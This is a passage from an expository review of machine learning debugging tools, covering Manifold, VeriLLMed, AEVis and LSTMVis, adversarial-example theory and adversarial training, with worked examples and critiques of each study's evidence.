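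More recent research applies the idea to language models. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) follows steps much like Manifold's. It isolates documents that LLaMA and Qwen label differently for relevance, then compares the wording of the documents each model filters out, and finds systematic differences. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model to assess the first model's answer. If the second model assigns the answer a low probability, the answer may be wrong. On three standard sets of questions, this method detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. It is particularly useful for confident errors, which the first model's uncertainty doesn't reveal.

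The method fails when both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another. These rates were about double the baselines or higher, and more accurate models agreed more often. A second strong model is therefore a weaker check on the first than one might expect. Manifold can still display shared errors because it colours the points by their true labels, but a method without labels would miss them.

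*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) also recommends comparing models with each other first. It sorts predictions into those that two models share and those that only one makes, then checks each set against the true labels.

### Comparing the features of two groups

After the user selects a symptom set, Manifold's second view compares the set's features with those of each class. For text, the features are short sequences of words, with values based on how often they occur. Each row is a feature, each column is a class, and bars show how common the feature is in the selected passages and in the class as a whole. The user can sort the rows to find the features that differ most.

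Manifold summarises the comparison with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of feature *i* in the selected passages and *q*ᵢ is its share in the class. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

For example, suppose we count only the words "old", "night" and "sea". They occur in the selected passages in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One author uses them in the proportions 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another in the proportions 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

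- For the first author, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.112 − 0.086 + 0, or about 0.025.
- For the second, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.805 + 0 − 0.220, or about 0.585.

The selected passages are much closer to the first author. Exchanging *P* and *Q* changes the measure's result, and the formula divides by zero if a selected passage contains a word that the class never uses.

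### The word "old"

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate Manifold on a public data set of passages from horror stories by three authors. A data scientist on their team trained twelve models and compared their log loss, the average of −ln(*s*), where *s* is the score a model gives to the true author. A lower log loss is better. A model that gave each author a score of 1/3 would have a log loss of 1.099, and one of the twelve did worse, at 1.174.

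The two best models were very different. One was a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word in both directions, and the other was naive Bayes, a simple statistical model that here used word frequencies. Their log losses were 0.479 and 0.489, which correspond to typical scores of about 0.62 and 0.61 for the true author, so she had little reason to prefer either based on log loss.

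In Manifold, the data scientist saw that each of the two models outperformed the other on a similar number of passages. She concluded that they might work well as an ensemble, which made sense to her because they work so differently. The paper doesn't give a log loss for the combination.

She then looked for passages that the LSTM got wrong and naive Bayes got right. For her symptom set, she selected those that the LSTM attributed to Lovecraft with high confidence, although Poe or Shelley had written them. Highlighting in the other plots showed that Poe had written most of them. When she sorted the features, "old" was the most frequent word in the selected passages, and Lovecraft used it often too. This suggested to her that the word had misled the LSTM and that she could remove it or reduce its weight.

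She may have been right, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- Naive Bayes, which relies directly on word frequencies, classified the same passages correctly. So the word "old" did not by itself make them impossible to classify.
- The LSTM had no separate feature for "old". Its inputs were word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, so there was no single weight to reduce. She could have deleted the word from the texts, but that would also have changed the sequence that the network reads.
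- The paper says that "old" may not discriminate among the three authors, but it also says that the other two used it less than Lovecraft. If so, the word is useful evidence on average, and removing it could cause new errors on passages that Lovecraft did write.

The data scientist could have tested the suspected cause by replacing "old" in the selected passages and checking whether the LSTM's score for Lovecraft fell. Confirming a repair would also have required retraining the model and trying it on new passages. Zhang and colleagues report neither test, and the case ends with a suspected cause and a recommendation.

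The paper says that the size of the shaded area in the divergence chart represents the divergence, but it takes the largest area, Poe's, to mean that the selected passages were most similar to his. By the usual definition, the largest divergence would mean they were least similar, so either the chart showed something other than the plain divergence or the interpretation was backwards. The point about Poe doesn't depend on the chart, because the true labels showed that he wrote most of the passages.

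### Predicting bike rentals

The second demonstration does include a change and a measurement. The task was to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using about 11,000 training examples and 6,500 test examples. The data included separate counts of rentals by registered and casual customers, which add up to the total. Before she started, the user removed both counts to prevent the kind of leak that spoiled the hospital model. She found this problem from simple correlations, not with Manifold.

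She trained five common types of model and measured their root mean squared logarithmic error:

RMSLE = √( (1/*N*) Σᵢ (ln(*ŷ*ᵢ + 1) − ln(*y*ᵢ + 1))² )

*N* is the number of hours in the data, *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted number of rentals in hour *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the actual number. Gradient-boosted trees had the lowest error, 0.357, followed by a random forest with 0.364. The other models had errors between 0.731 and 1.159.

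For this kind of task, Manifold plots the two models' errors against each other. A point in the upper right is an hour for which both predictions were too high, and a point in the lower left is one for which both were too low. *A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026), which proposes a similar plot, explains that predictions alone are not enough because similar models can make quite different mistakes.

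The user selected two groups of hours, those that both models overestimated and those that both underestimated. Manifold ranked the features by how much their distributions differed between the two groups. The hour of the day, the temperature and the wind speed differed a lot, while the month, the season and the weather category differed little.

She built new features from these differences by mapping each value of an original feature to the difference between the two groups at that value. For instance, hour 17 became 103 and hour 22 became −60. She then trained a stacking model, which learns to correct the remaining errors of earlier models. Its error was 0.341.

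The improvement is 0.016, or about 4.5%. This means the typical prediction went from being wrong by a factor of about 1.43 to about 1.41.

Manifold helped the user select the two groups and showed her which features separated them. She thought of the new features herself, and she had to train the stacking model outside the tool because neither of Manifold's two views can train a model. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from what she saw, because she added the new features and the stacking model at the same time and the paper gives no result for either alone. Gradient boosting already fits each new tree to the errors of the previous ones, so a further round of correction might have lowered the error without any new features.

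The paper also doesn't say whether the selected hours came from the data on which she measured the final error. If they did, the new features contained information about the answers, and the measured gain would be too optimistic. The paper reports the refinement's overall effect but not whether the models became less prone to underestimating, so we don't know if it repaired the fault that prompted it.

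### Manifold at Uber

Zhang and colleagues collected feedback from two AI researchers, three data scientists and five engineers at the company. The participants said they usually began debugging by looking for the inputs with the worst errors, and that this was tedious with even four or five models because most performance measures describe one model at a time. All ten found the paired plots helpful. One data scientist described using the models as "different lenses to examine data". The negative half of the axes confused two data scientists until they had some practice.

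This is useful evidence that the tool suited their work. But these people had taken part in the project, and, as with Prospector, nobody compared working with the tool to working without it.

Uber's account of the tool, a January 2019 article also called *Manifold*, describes an in-house version that replaces the scatterplots with curves and uses an algorithm to group the inputs by how well the models perform on them. The research paper had argued against automatic grouping because users found it hard to understand why certain points belonged together. The new workflow has three steps, "Compare", "Slice" and "Attribute", and does not include refinement.

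In the first of the article's two examples from the company, the Uber Eats team added features to a model that predicts delivery times, but overall performance barely changed. Manifold divided the test data into four groups. The new model was no better in three of them but slightly better in the fourth, where the old model's predictions had been worst. The team concluded that the new features helped with the hardest orders. This is possible, but the grouping makes such a result likely even if the features are useless. An order can land in the worst group partly because the old model's error on it happened to be large, and a second model that makes somewhat different errors will tend to do better there. Repeating the comparison on new orders, with the group defined in advance, would distinguish between the two explanations.

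In the second example, Uber's safety team wanted to know why a model missed some trips that led to incidents. The missed trips tended to have low values for several features, and so did most trips without incidents. The team decided that the model relied too heavily on these features. The article suggests finding features that separate the two kinds of trip, or training a separate model for trips with low values, but it doesn't say that anyone tried either.

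Uber released the tool to the public a year later. In *Open Sourcing Manifold, a Visual Debugging Tool for Machine Learning*, Li (2020) wrote that users could quickly "validate or reject their hypothesis" by selecting different slices of the data. Comparing slices can rule out some hypotheses. If the LSTM were just as wrong on passages without "old", the word would be an unlikely cause. But the passages with "old" may differ from the rest in other ways, so a slice that fits the hypothesis doesn't prove it.

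### Does Manifold refine models?

The 2018 paper names refinement as the third phase of its workflow, while the 2019 review lists Manifold among the tools that stop at diagnosis. They differ mostly in whether they describe the software or the people who use it.

For Zhang and colleagues, refinement means that the user builds what she has learned into a new model and tests it. They also call this phase verification, because they accept that an explanation "may not necessarily have a causal relationship with the *symptom*", and the test is supposed to determine whether it does. Spinner and colleagues are concerned with what a tool outputs, and Manifold outputs pictures, not transition functions. However, it isn't obvious how they apply this criterion, since they list DeepCompare, another system for comparing models visually, under refinement and don't explain how it differs from Manifold.

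The 2019 classification describes the software better. The bike case shows that a user can change a model after diagnosing it, but that is true of almost any diagnosis tool. The author case shows that users can skip verification even when it is part of the stated workflow.

Zhang and colleagues say users might skip verification because it can be "both expensive and challenging", since it requires another round of training and testing. Users also need a thorough understanding of how the model works internally, or they won't know how to turn the explanation into a change. This requirement is awkward for a tool whose main advantage is that it works without any knowledge of the model's internals. For example, the feature view showed the word "old", but the LSTM had no corresponding feature to remove.

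### VeriLLMed and medical reasoning

*XALIGN* (2026) still cites Manifold as an example of interactive model comparison. But a language model that answers a medical question can also write out its reasoning, and comparing scores and word counts would miss errors in the steps. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual analytics system for finding such errors. It compares the reasoning with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, rather than with a second model.

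The system works in four steps:

1. A language model (GPT-5-mini in the experiments) answers a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis. It also writes its reasoning as a chain of linked concepts, for example from a symptom to a disease.
2. The system matches these concepts to entries in the graph, which includes 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms. If there is no exact match, it looks for an entry with a very similar meaning, and if that fails, a language model picks one from a list of candidates.
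3. It finds the shortest paths in the graph from the concepts in the question to the correct diagnosis. A language model removes paths that are irrelevant to the case, and the rest serve as the reference.
4. It compares the model's chain with the reference and sorts the differences into three types of error.

Suppose the correct diagnosis is lupus and the model answers influenza. A *missing error* occurs if the model's chain leaves out a concept in the reference, such as a rash, that leads to lupus but not to influenza in the graph. A *relation error* is a step between two concepts that no path in the graph connects. A *branch error* is a step that the graph allows, but from a concept that leads to lupus to one that doesn't.

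The system then groups errors that involve the same concepts, so a developer can look for a recurring pattern instead of reading failed cases one by one. Each group is a symptom set defined by both the reasoning and the wrong answer.

The graph may be incomplete or out of date, in which case the comparison would count a sound step as an error. The chain of concepts may also be unreliable, because the model writes it on request. Xiang and colleagues ask for a structured chain partly because earlier research found that free-form explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but a structured chain could do the same. A missing error shows that the model didn't mention the rash, but the rash may still have affected its answer.

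Six experts who had not helped design the system tried it and were then interviewed. All six thought it suited the way they look for errors, and they most often praised the view that shows wrong reasoning beside the reference. This evaluation did not compare working with the tool to working without it either.

Two other experts, who had taken part in the design, used the system on a set of medical exam questions and then tried to correct the problems they found. The model's accuracy on these questions was 81.5%. The first expert noticed that it often failed to combine fever with other findings, and chose an infection when the right answer was an inflammatory or immune disease. He collected similar questions from outside the analysed cases and added them, with their answers, to the model's prompt. The model then correctly answered all eight cases in this group that it had previously got wrong,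 and its overall accuracy rose to 84.3%.

The second expert found that the model tended to link itching to skin diseases when it should have considered diseases of the whole body. He added examples of that pattern to the prompt. The model then corrected its errors on the cases that fit the pattern, and its accuracy rose to 85.5%.

These experts went further than the data scientist who suspected "old", because they acted on a diagnosis and checked the specific cases that had led to it. But they changed only the prompt, outside the system, and left the model's weights alone. They also retested on the same questions in which they had found the patterns. New questions about fever and itching would show whether the correction carries over to other patients. It would also be useful to test a prompt with the same number of unrelated examples, since worked examples can improve a model's answers even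 if they don't address the diagnosed fault.

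## Tracing adversarial images through a network with AEVis

Prospector, Manifold and VeriLLMed work from a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't show where inside a model an error begins. AEVis, another tool on the 2019 list, is designed to show this for deliberately provoked errors. It traces an image through the layers of a neural network, then traces a copy that an attacker has altered very slightly to make the network misclassify it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Tsinghua University, presented the tool in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) published an extended version under the same title.

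### How tiny changes add up

An attacker starts with an image *x* that a classifier gets right and looks for a change δ that satisfies two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and *C*(*x* + δ) ≠ *C*(*x*)

Here *C*(*x*) is the predicted class, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that people don't notice the difference. The altered image *x* + δ is an adversarial example. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong class, while in a non-targeted attack any wrong class will do. The size of the change is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel value or as the Euclidean length of δ.

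A linear classifier shows why such small changes can work. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and computes the score *s* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. It outputs "panda" if the score is positive and "monkey" if it is negative. One panda image has a score of 0.2. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε = 0.05 lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative weight by that amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so all 1,000 changes together lower it by 0.5, from 0.2 to −0.3.

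Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only √1,000 × 0.0005, or about 0.016, because most of the changes would cancel out. A classifier can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against an attacker. Real images are easier to attack because they have more inputs. The images in the AEVis studies measure 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which gives about 268,000 inputs. With that many weights of the same size, a change of only 0.0002 per input would lower the score by more than 0.5.

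Undoing any one of the 1,000 changes would raise the score by only 0.0005. So it makes little sense to ask which change caused the error, and that is a problem for any tool that looks for a single cause.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but an attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score changes with each input. In this white-box attack, the attacker changes the input slightly in the most harmful direction and can then repeat the calculation. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and uses adversarial examples made for another network, since these often fool other networks too.

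### Extracting a datapath

The AEVis team worked with researchers who had just won both the targeted and the non-targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. These researchers wanted to know which neurons were responsible for a given prediction, and until then had usually picked those with the highest activations. Liu and colleagues show that this method can mislead, using a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog for which the most active neuron detects a ball.

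AEVis instead looks for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the prediction. These neurons and the connections between them form the image's datapath. The 2018 version states the task as an optimisation problem:

minimise (*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*; *S*))² + λ|*S*|²

Here *p*(*x*) is the network's prediction for image *x*, *p*(*x*; *S*) is its prediction when only the neurons in the set *S* contribute, and |*S*| is the number of neurons in *S*. The number λ determines how strongly the method penalises large sets.

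A network can have millions of neurons, so nobody can try every subset. Liu and colleagues simplify the problem in four ways:

1. They solve it separately for each layer and combine the results.
2. They select feature maps, not individual neurons. A feature map is a group of neurons that share the same weights, so they all detect the same feature at different places in the image. This reduces the choice in one layer from more than a million neurons to thousands of maps.
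3. They replace the choice between keeping and dropping map *j* with a number *z*ⱼ between 0 and 1, by which they multiply the map's activations.
4. They estimate the effect of this multiplication from a single gradient calculation:

*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*; *z*) ≈ Σⱼ (1 − *z*ⱼ) *a*ⱼ · ∂*p*/∂*a*ⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the activations in map *j*, and ∂*p*/∂*a*ⱼ is the sensitivity of the prediction to them. A map matters if it is active and the prediction depends on it. Suppose a ball map has an activation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.001, while an ear map has an activation of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.1. The ball map contributes 0.01 and the ear map 0.4, although the ball map is more active. On the sheepdog photograph, the method left out the ball map. It also selected a map for white stripes with dark edges, which puzzled the team until they looked at more sheepdogs and noticed the white strip between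 the eyes.

The shortcuts make the result less reliable. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but setting *z*ⱼ to 0 turns off a whole feature map. Turning off maps can also put the network into a state that no real image would produce, much as partial dependence can evaluate a model on combinations of values that no patient could have.

### What the 2020 version changed

Cao and colleagues dropped the gradient shortcut and instead find the values of *z* by gradual training, which usually takes a few minutes. They also changed the objective, because different feature maps in a network can detect nearly the same thing. In a small test network, they found two equally good datapaths for one picture of a deer, each containing a different map that detected the deer's head. Two images can therefore seem to take different routes through a network only because the method picked different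 near-duplicate maps.

The new objective for image *i* favours maps that the method has already selected for earlier images:

minimise (*p*(*x*ᵢ) − *p*(*x*ᵢ; *z*ᵢ))² + λ|*z*ᵢ| + γ Σⱼ ‖*z*ⱼ − *z*ᵢ‖

The sum covers the images whose datapaths are already known, and γ sets the strength of the preference. For example, a user can extract the datapath of the adversarial image first, then those of the normal images it is compared with. The preference reduces the effect of arbitrary choices, but it also creates some of the similarity between datapaths. A separation between two datapaths is therefore stronger evidence than their coming together.

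The 2020 version compares three kinds of image. If an attacker has altered a panda so that the network outputs "monkey", they are the adversarial panda, the original panda (the normal source image) and real monkeys (the normal target images). The user moves through three levels of detail:

- The network view draws each datapath as a curve running through the layers, with the adversarial image in the middle. The distance between curves represents the difference between datapaths. The user can see where the adversarial image diverges from the panda and where it merges with the monkey.
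- The layer view opens one layer and shows its feature maps as nested rectangles, grouped by which datapaths share them. The fill of each rectangle shows either how much the map's activation differs between two images or how much the map contributes to a later result.
- The neuron view displays a heat map of where in the image a feature map is active, along with example images of what it detects. To find the relevant part of each example, the program covers one patch of 8 by 8 pixels at a time and records how much the activation changes.

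The user can also mark a region of a heat map and trace it backwards. AEVis then searches for the smallest set of earlier feature maps that preserves the activations in that region. The search takes about five seconds.

### A panda classified as a monkey

Both papers study ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier. In the 2018 study, it correctly classified 96.3% of 1,000 normal images but only 0.9% of the adversarial versions. One of the competition winners chose an adversarial image of a panda's head that the network classified as a guenon, a type of monkey. He preferred images whose scores on a separate detection measure were only moderately suspicious, because he expected the changes in them to be subtle but have a large effect.

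His analysis in the 2020 paper began with the question of why the network no longer output "panda":

1. He opened a layer where the adversarial image had clearly diverged from the original and picked the feature map with the largest difference in activation. It detects round black patches, such as a panda's ear or eye. It was active at one ear in the original and inactive there in the altered image.
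2. He marked the ear and traced it back to the layer where the divergence began. The map that contributed most detects boundaries between black and white, and it had missed the outline of the ear in the altered image.
3. He repeated the process from two deeper layers and arrived at the same boundary map both times.

He then traced back from the layer where the adversarial image merged with the monkeys to find out why the network output "monkey". A map that detects monkeys was active near the top of the adversarial image, where he saw nothing like a monkey. He followed it back to a map for monkey faces, and from there to one for animals' eyes. He found a small spot in the top right corner that looked like an eye and seemed to come from the attacker's noise. He concluded that the noise had hidden the outline of the ear and created a false eye, and that these two errors had spread through the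 later layers.

The same expert had studied this picture in 2018 and explained the monkey prediction differently. He had noticed a dark strip with a lighter strip on each side in the top right corner, a typical feature of a guenon's face. In 2020 he saw that the original panda picture also contains this pattern, but the network's face detector did not respond to it there, so the pattern alone could not explain the error. Since the 2018 explanation had seemed convincing enough to publish, the more detailed one from 2020 also needs testing.

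VGG-16, an older classifier with fewer layers, made a different mistake and classified the altered panda as a beagle, with a score of 0.46. The second expert traced the error to a feature map for black noses, which was active at the panda's black ear.

### From divergence to a root cause

AEVis can locate the layers where the estimated datapaths diverge and merge, and the feature maps whose activations differ. The expert inferred that the missed outline was the root cause by following the largest contributor at each step. But the noise covers the whole image and changes many feature maps at once, so the largest contribution may be only a small part of the total, as in the linear classifier.

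An intervention could test his explanation. One could replace the boundary map's activations with those from the original panda while the network processes the altered one. A change in the output back to "panda" would be good evidence that this map is critical. If the output remained "monkey", other maps must carry enough of the error to produce it without this one. One could also remove the noise from only the top right corner and check whether the score for "monkey" drops. Neither paper reports a test like this.

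The 2018 paper checks the extraction method only by inspecting examples. Cao and colleagues add a quantitative test, but they have no true datapaths to compare with, so they count how often their method finds the expected divergence and merging. For each misclassified adversarial image, they take 20 normal images of the wrong class. At each layer *i*, they compute

*diff*(*i*) = distance(adversarial, source) − distance(adversarial, target)

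The pattern counts as present if this difference rises at each of the last eight layers and reaches its maximum at the end. The top-*K* score is the average number of times the pattern occurs among the *K* target images with the most similar datapaths. The scores below are averages over 100 classes. DGR is an earlier method for finding critical parts of a network.

| | DGR | AEVis (2020) |
|---|---|---|
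| Top-1 score | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| Top-3 score | 0.064 | 0.123 |
| Top-5 score | 0.123 | 0.209 |

AEVis clearly finds the pattern more often. But the maximum top-5 score is 5, so 0.209 means the pattern appeared in only about 4% of the comparisons, or about 8% for pandas. Either the criterion is too strict, or the clear divergence and merging in the panda case is unusual. Finding the pattern more often also doesn't prove that the selected maps cause the errors.

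The competition winner said the 2018 version helped him find causes "quickly and effectively". He also suspected that different adversarial examples have different subtle causes. As with Manifold, the people who gave feedback had helped design the tool. Only one of the two experts took part in the 2020 evaluation.

### The defences that AEVis was meant to inspire

Liu and colleagues hoped that AEVis would lead to better defences. They write that existing ones are "often very heavy" and tend to reduce performance on large, complex data sets, because researchers don't understand adversarial examples well enough. If only a few neurons were vulnerable, developers might be able to protect those and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

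However, the complaint by Spinner and colleagues is accurate for AEVis. The experts don't propose a specific defence in either paper, and neither team builds or tests one. Both the 2018 and 2020 papers leave targeted defences to future research. They also suggest a monitoring system that would detect and remove suspicious images, which would protect users without changing the classifier.

### Real but fragile patterns

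Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network fooled by adversarial images may have learned something true about its data. Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Researchers who search for vulnerable neurons, by contrast, assume that something in the network has gone wrong.

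In their framework, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, and the label *y* is 1 or −1. In simplified form, a feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

This means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the most harmful change allowed:

E[ min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0, where the minimum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

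Useful features that are not robust are real but fragile patterns. Suppose that in panda images each of the linear classifier's 1,000 inputs is shifted by 0.02 in the direction of its weight, and in monkey images by 0.02 the other way. This gives pandas a score of 0.2 and monkeys a score of −0.2, on both training and new images. An attacker who can change each input by 0.05 can turn a panda's shift of 0.02 into −0.03, which is a stronger monkey pattern than real monkey images have. The original pattern isn't a spurious correlation, because it predicts the label on new images unless someone deliberately alters them.

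Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such patterns, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they chose a new class and altered the image slightly until the classifier predicted that class.
3. They gave the altered image the new class as its label. A picture might still look like a dog to a person but now have the label "cat".
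4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

They repeated this with a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These are the accuracies on the original test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
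| Altered, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because, if every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learned the visible shapes would get the test images wrong. The new classifier must have learned a good deal from the faint changes, and these must correspond to something in unaltered images.

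Another experiment used a network that already resisted attacks to construct images that mostly contained the patterns that network relied on. A new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both normal and attacked test images. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the training data as well as the network and training method.

If this account is right, it weakens the case for protecting only a few neurons, because a network can use the same fragile pattern in many feature maps, and a new network trained on the same data would probably learn it again. It also explains why attacks transfer from one network to another. Among five types of network, those that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with attacks designed for the original classifier.

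Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as models rely on fragile patterns, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. The AEVis expert explained the error in terms of ears, eyes and faces. These words may accurately describe what the later feature maps usually detect, but they could leave out the faint patterns in the noise that activated those maps.

### Objections and another explanation

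The relabelling experiment shows that fragile patterns exist, but it does not show that every adversarial example exploits one. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a classifier trained on them did not learn to classify normal images well. These examples seem to exploit peculiarities of a single network, so a tool that inspects that network might be more useful against them. Ilyas and colleagues discuss this result and accept that vulnerability can have other sources.

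Goh raised a different objection, that the small changes may also carry some information about robust, visible features. He found that this information could explain a small part of the accuracy when the new class was random. It does not explain the accuracy well in the other version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

The results have held up. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups published comments on them, and even the initial sceptics replicated and extended them. The paper also raises the question of whether the patterns are real aspects of the world. A pattern can predict labels across a whole data set without being a property of pandas or monkeys.

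Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, again look for the cause inside the network, but in superposition rather than in a few neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap slightly, so every active feature also activates others a little. This is usually harmless because only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many together, and their small contributions add up as they did in the linear classifier. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

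Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced their superposition. The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis instead used a second network to separate ResNet18's activations into features. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. This suggests that the attack disturbed many features rather than disabling a single ear detector, though it doesn't show which of the extra features affected the output.

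### Training on attacked images

The most widely used defence, adversarial training, doesn't look for a cause inside the network. It changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss *L*, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ: E[ max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

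In practice, the algorithm alternates between attacking the current network to find a harmful δ for each training image and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

For the linear classifier, the worst change lowers a panda's score by ε Σᵢ|*w*ᵢ|, which is 0.5. Adversarial training therefore treats the panda as if its score were −0.3 and has to find other weights. Suppose another input represents the size of the dark patches and is 1 for pandas and −1 for monkeys. If the classifier gives this input a weight of 0.2 and ignores the other 1,000, the panda's score is still 0.2, but the attacker can lower it only to 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19.

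For adversarial training, the developers needed a way to generate attacks, a limit on their size and enough computing power. They could do it without AEVis, and without identifying a vulnerable neuron or even knowing that the faint pattern existed. Liu and colleagues already described it as a natural defence in 2018. Under the theory of fragile patterns, which came later, the method works because it discourages the network from using patterns an attacker can reverse.

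Adversarial training is not a complete repair. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which new kinds of attack fooled adversarially trained networks. The training also requires a lot of computation and tends to lower accuracy on normal images, because the network loses patterns that helped it classify them. A targeted defence might avoid some of these drawbacks, which is the best reason to keep looking for causes inside the network.

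Image classifiers were still vulnerable to adversarial examples as of 2025. Gorton and Lewis wrote that year that these examples still had no widely accepted explanation and that adversarial training was still the dominant defence. Other methods can certify a prediction, guaranteeing that no change to the image below a certain size will alter it.

Researchers also disagree about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a network without superposition can represent fewer features. Ilyas and colleagues describe simple cases in which robust training reduces accuracy, but also one in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training doesn't find it because many other classifiers are just as accurate on normal data.

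## Inspecting hidden states, from LSTMVis to language models

AEVis traces an image through a network in a single pass, from the first layer to the last. A network that processes text one word at a time also has to store information about earlier words, which it does in its hidden state. Since 2016, researchers have built tools for inspecting hidden states, first in small recurrent networks and later in large language models. Several of these tools also let the user change an internal value or choice and see the effect on the output, a test the AEVis studies did not include.

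### How a recurrent network carries a hidden state

A recurrent network applies the same calculation to every word:

*h*ₜ = RNN(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents word *t*, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous word, and *h*ₜ is the new hidden state. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which halves its value at each word and then adds 1 if the word is "not". As the network reads "not very good", the unit takes the values 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Only the final 0.25 distinguishes the phrase from "very good".

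Ten words later, the trace would have shrunk to about 0.0002. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a different update rule that makes it better at learning connections between distant words. The network that misclassified Poe as Lovecraft in the Manifold study was an LSTM.

A language model uses the hidden state to predict the next word:

*p*(next word) = softmax(*W* *h*ₜ + *b*)

The weights *W* and constants *b* turn the hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Real networks have hundreds of hidden units, and most of their values change at every word. An analyst can print all the values after a bad prediction, but they have no labels to show what each one represents.

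### Selecting units in LSTMVis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented a tool that draws every unit as a line running across the words of a text. The user marks a phrase of interest and sets a threshold, and the tool selects the units that are "on", meaning that they stay at or above the threshold for the whole phrase.

Their example is the phrase "a little prince". The values in this table are invented, for a network with six units.

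| Unit | met | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The user can narrow the selection in steps:

1. With a threshold of 0.3, units 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 are on throughout the phrase. Unit 5 drops out at "little".
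2. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes unit 3.
3. Requiring the units to be off at the word before the phrase removes unit 2, which was already on at "met".
4. Requiring them to be off at the word after it removes unit 4. Units 1 and 6 remain, and they switch on and off exactly with the phrase.

LSTMVis then searches a large collection of text for passages with a similar pattern. If *S*₁ is the set of selected units and *S*₂ is the set of units that are on throughout another passage, the tool ranks passages by the size of their overlap, |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂|. It breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer extra units, and then by length. Suppose the user stops after the second step, so that *S*₁ contains units 1, 2, 4 and 6. Units 1, 2 and 4 are on throughout "the old king", and units 1, 2, 4 and 5 are on throughout "a tall tower". Both passages share three units with the selection, but "the old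 king" ranks higher because "a tall tower" also has unit 5 on. The user sees the 50 best matches and looks for what they have in common.

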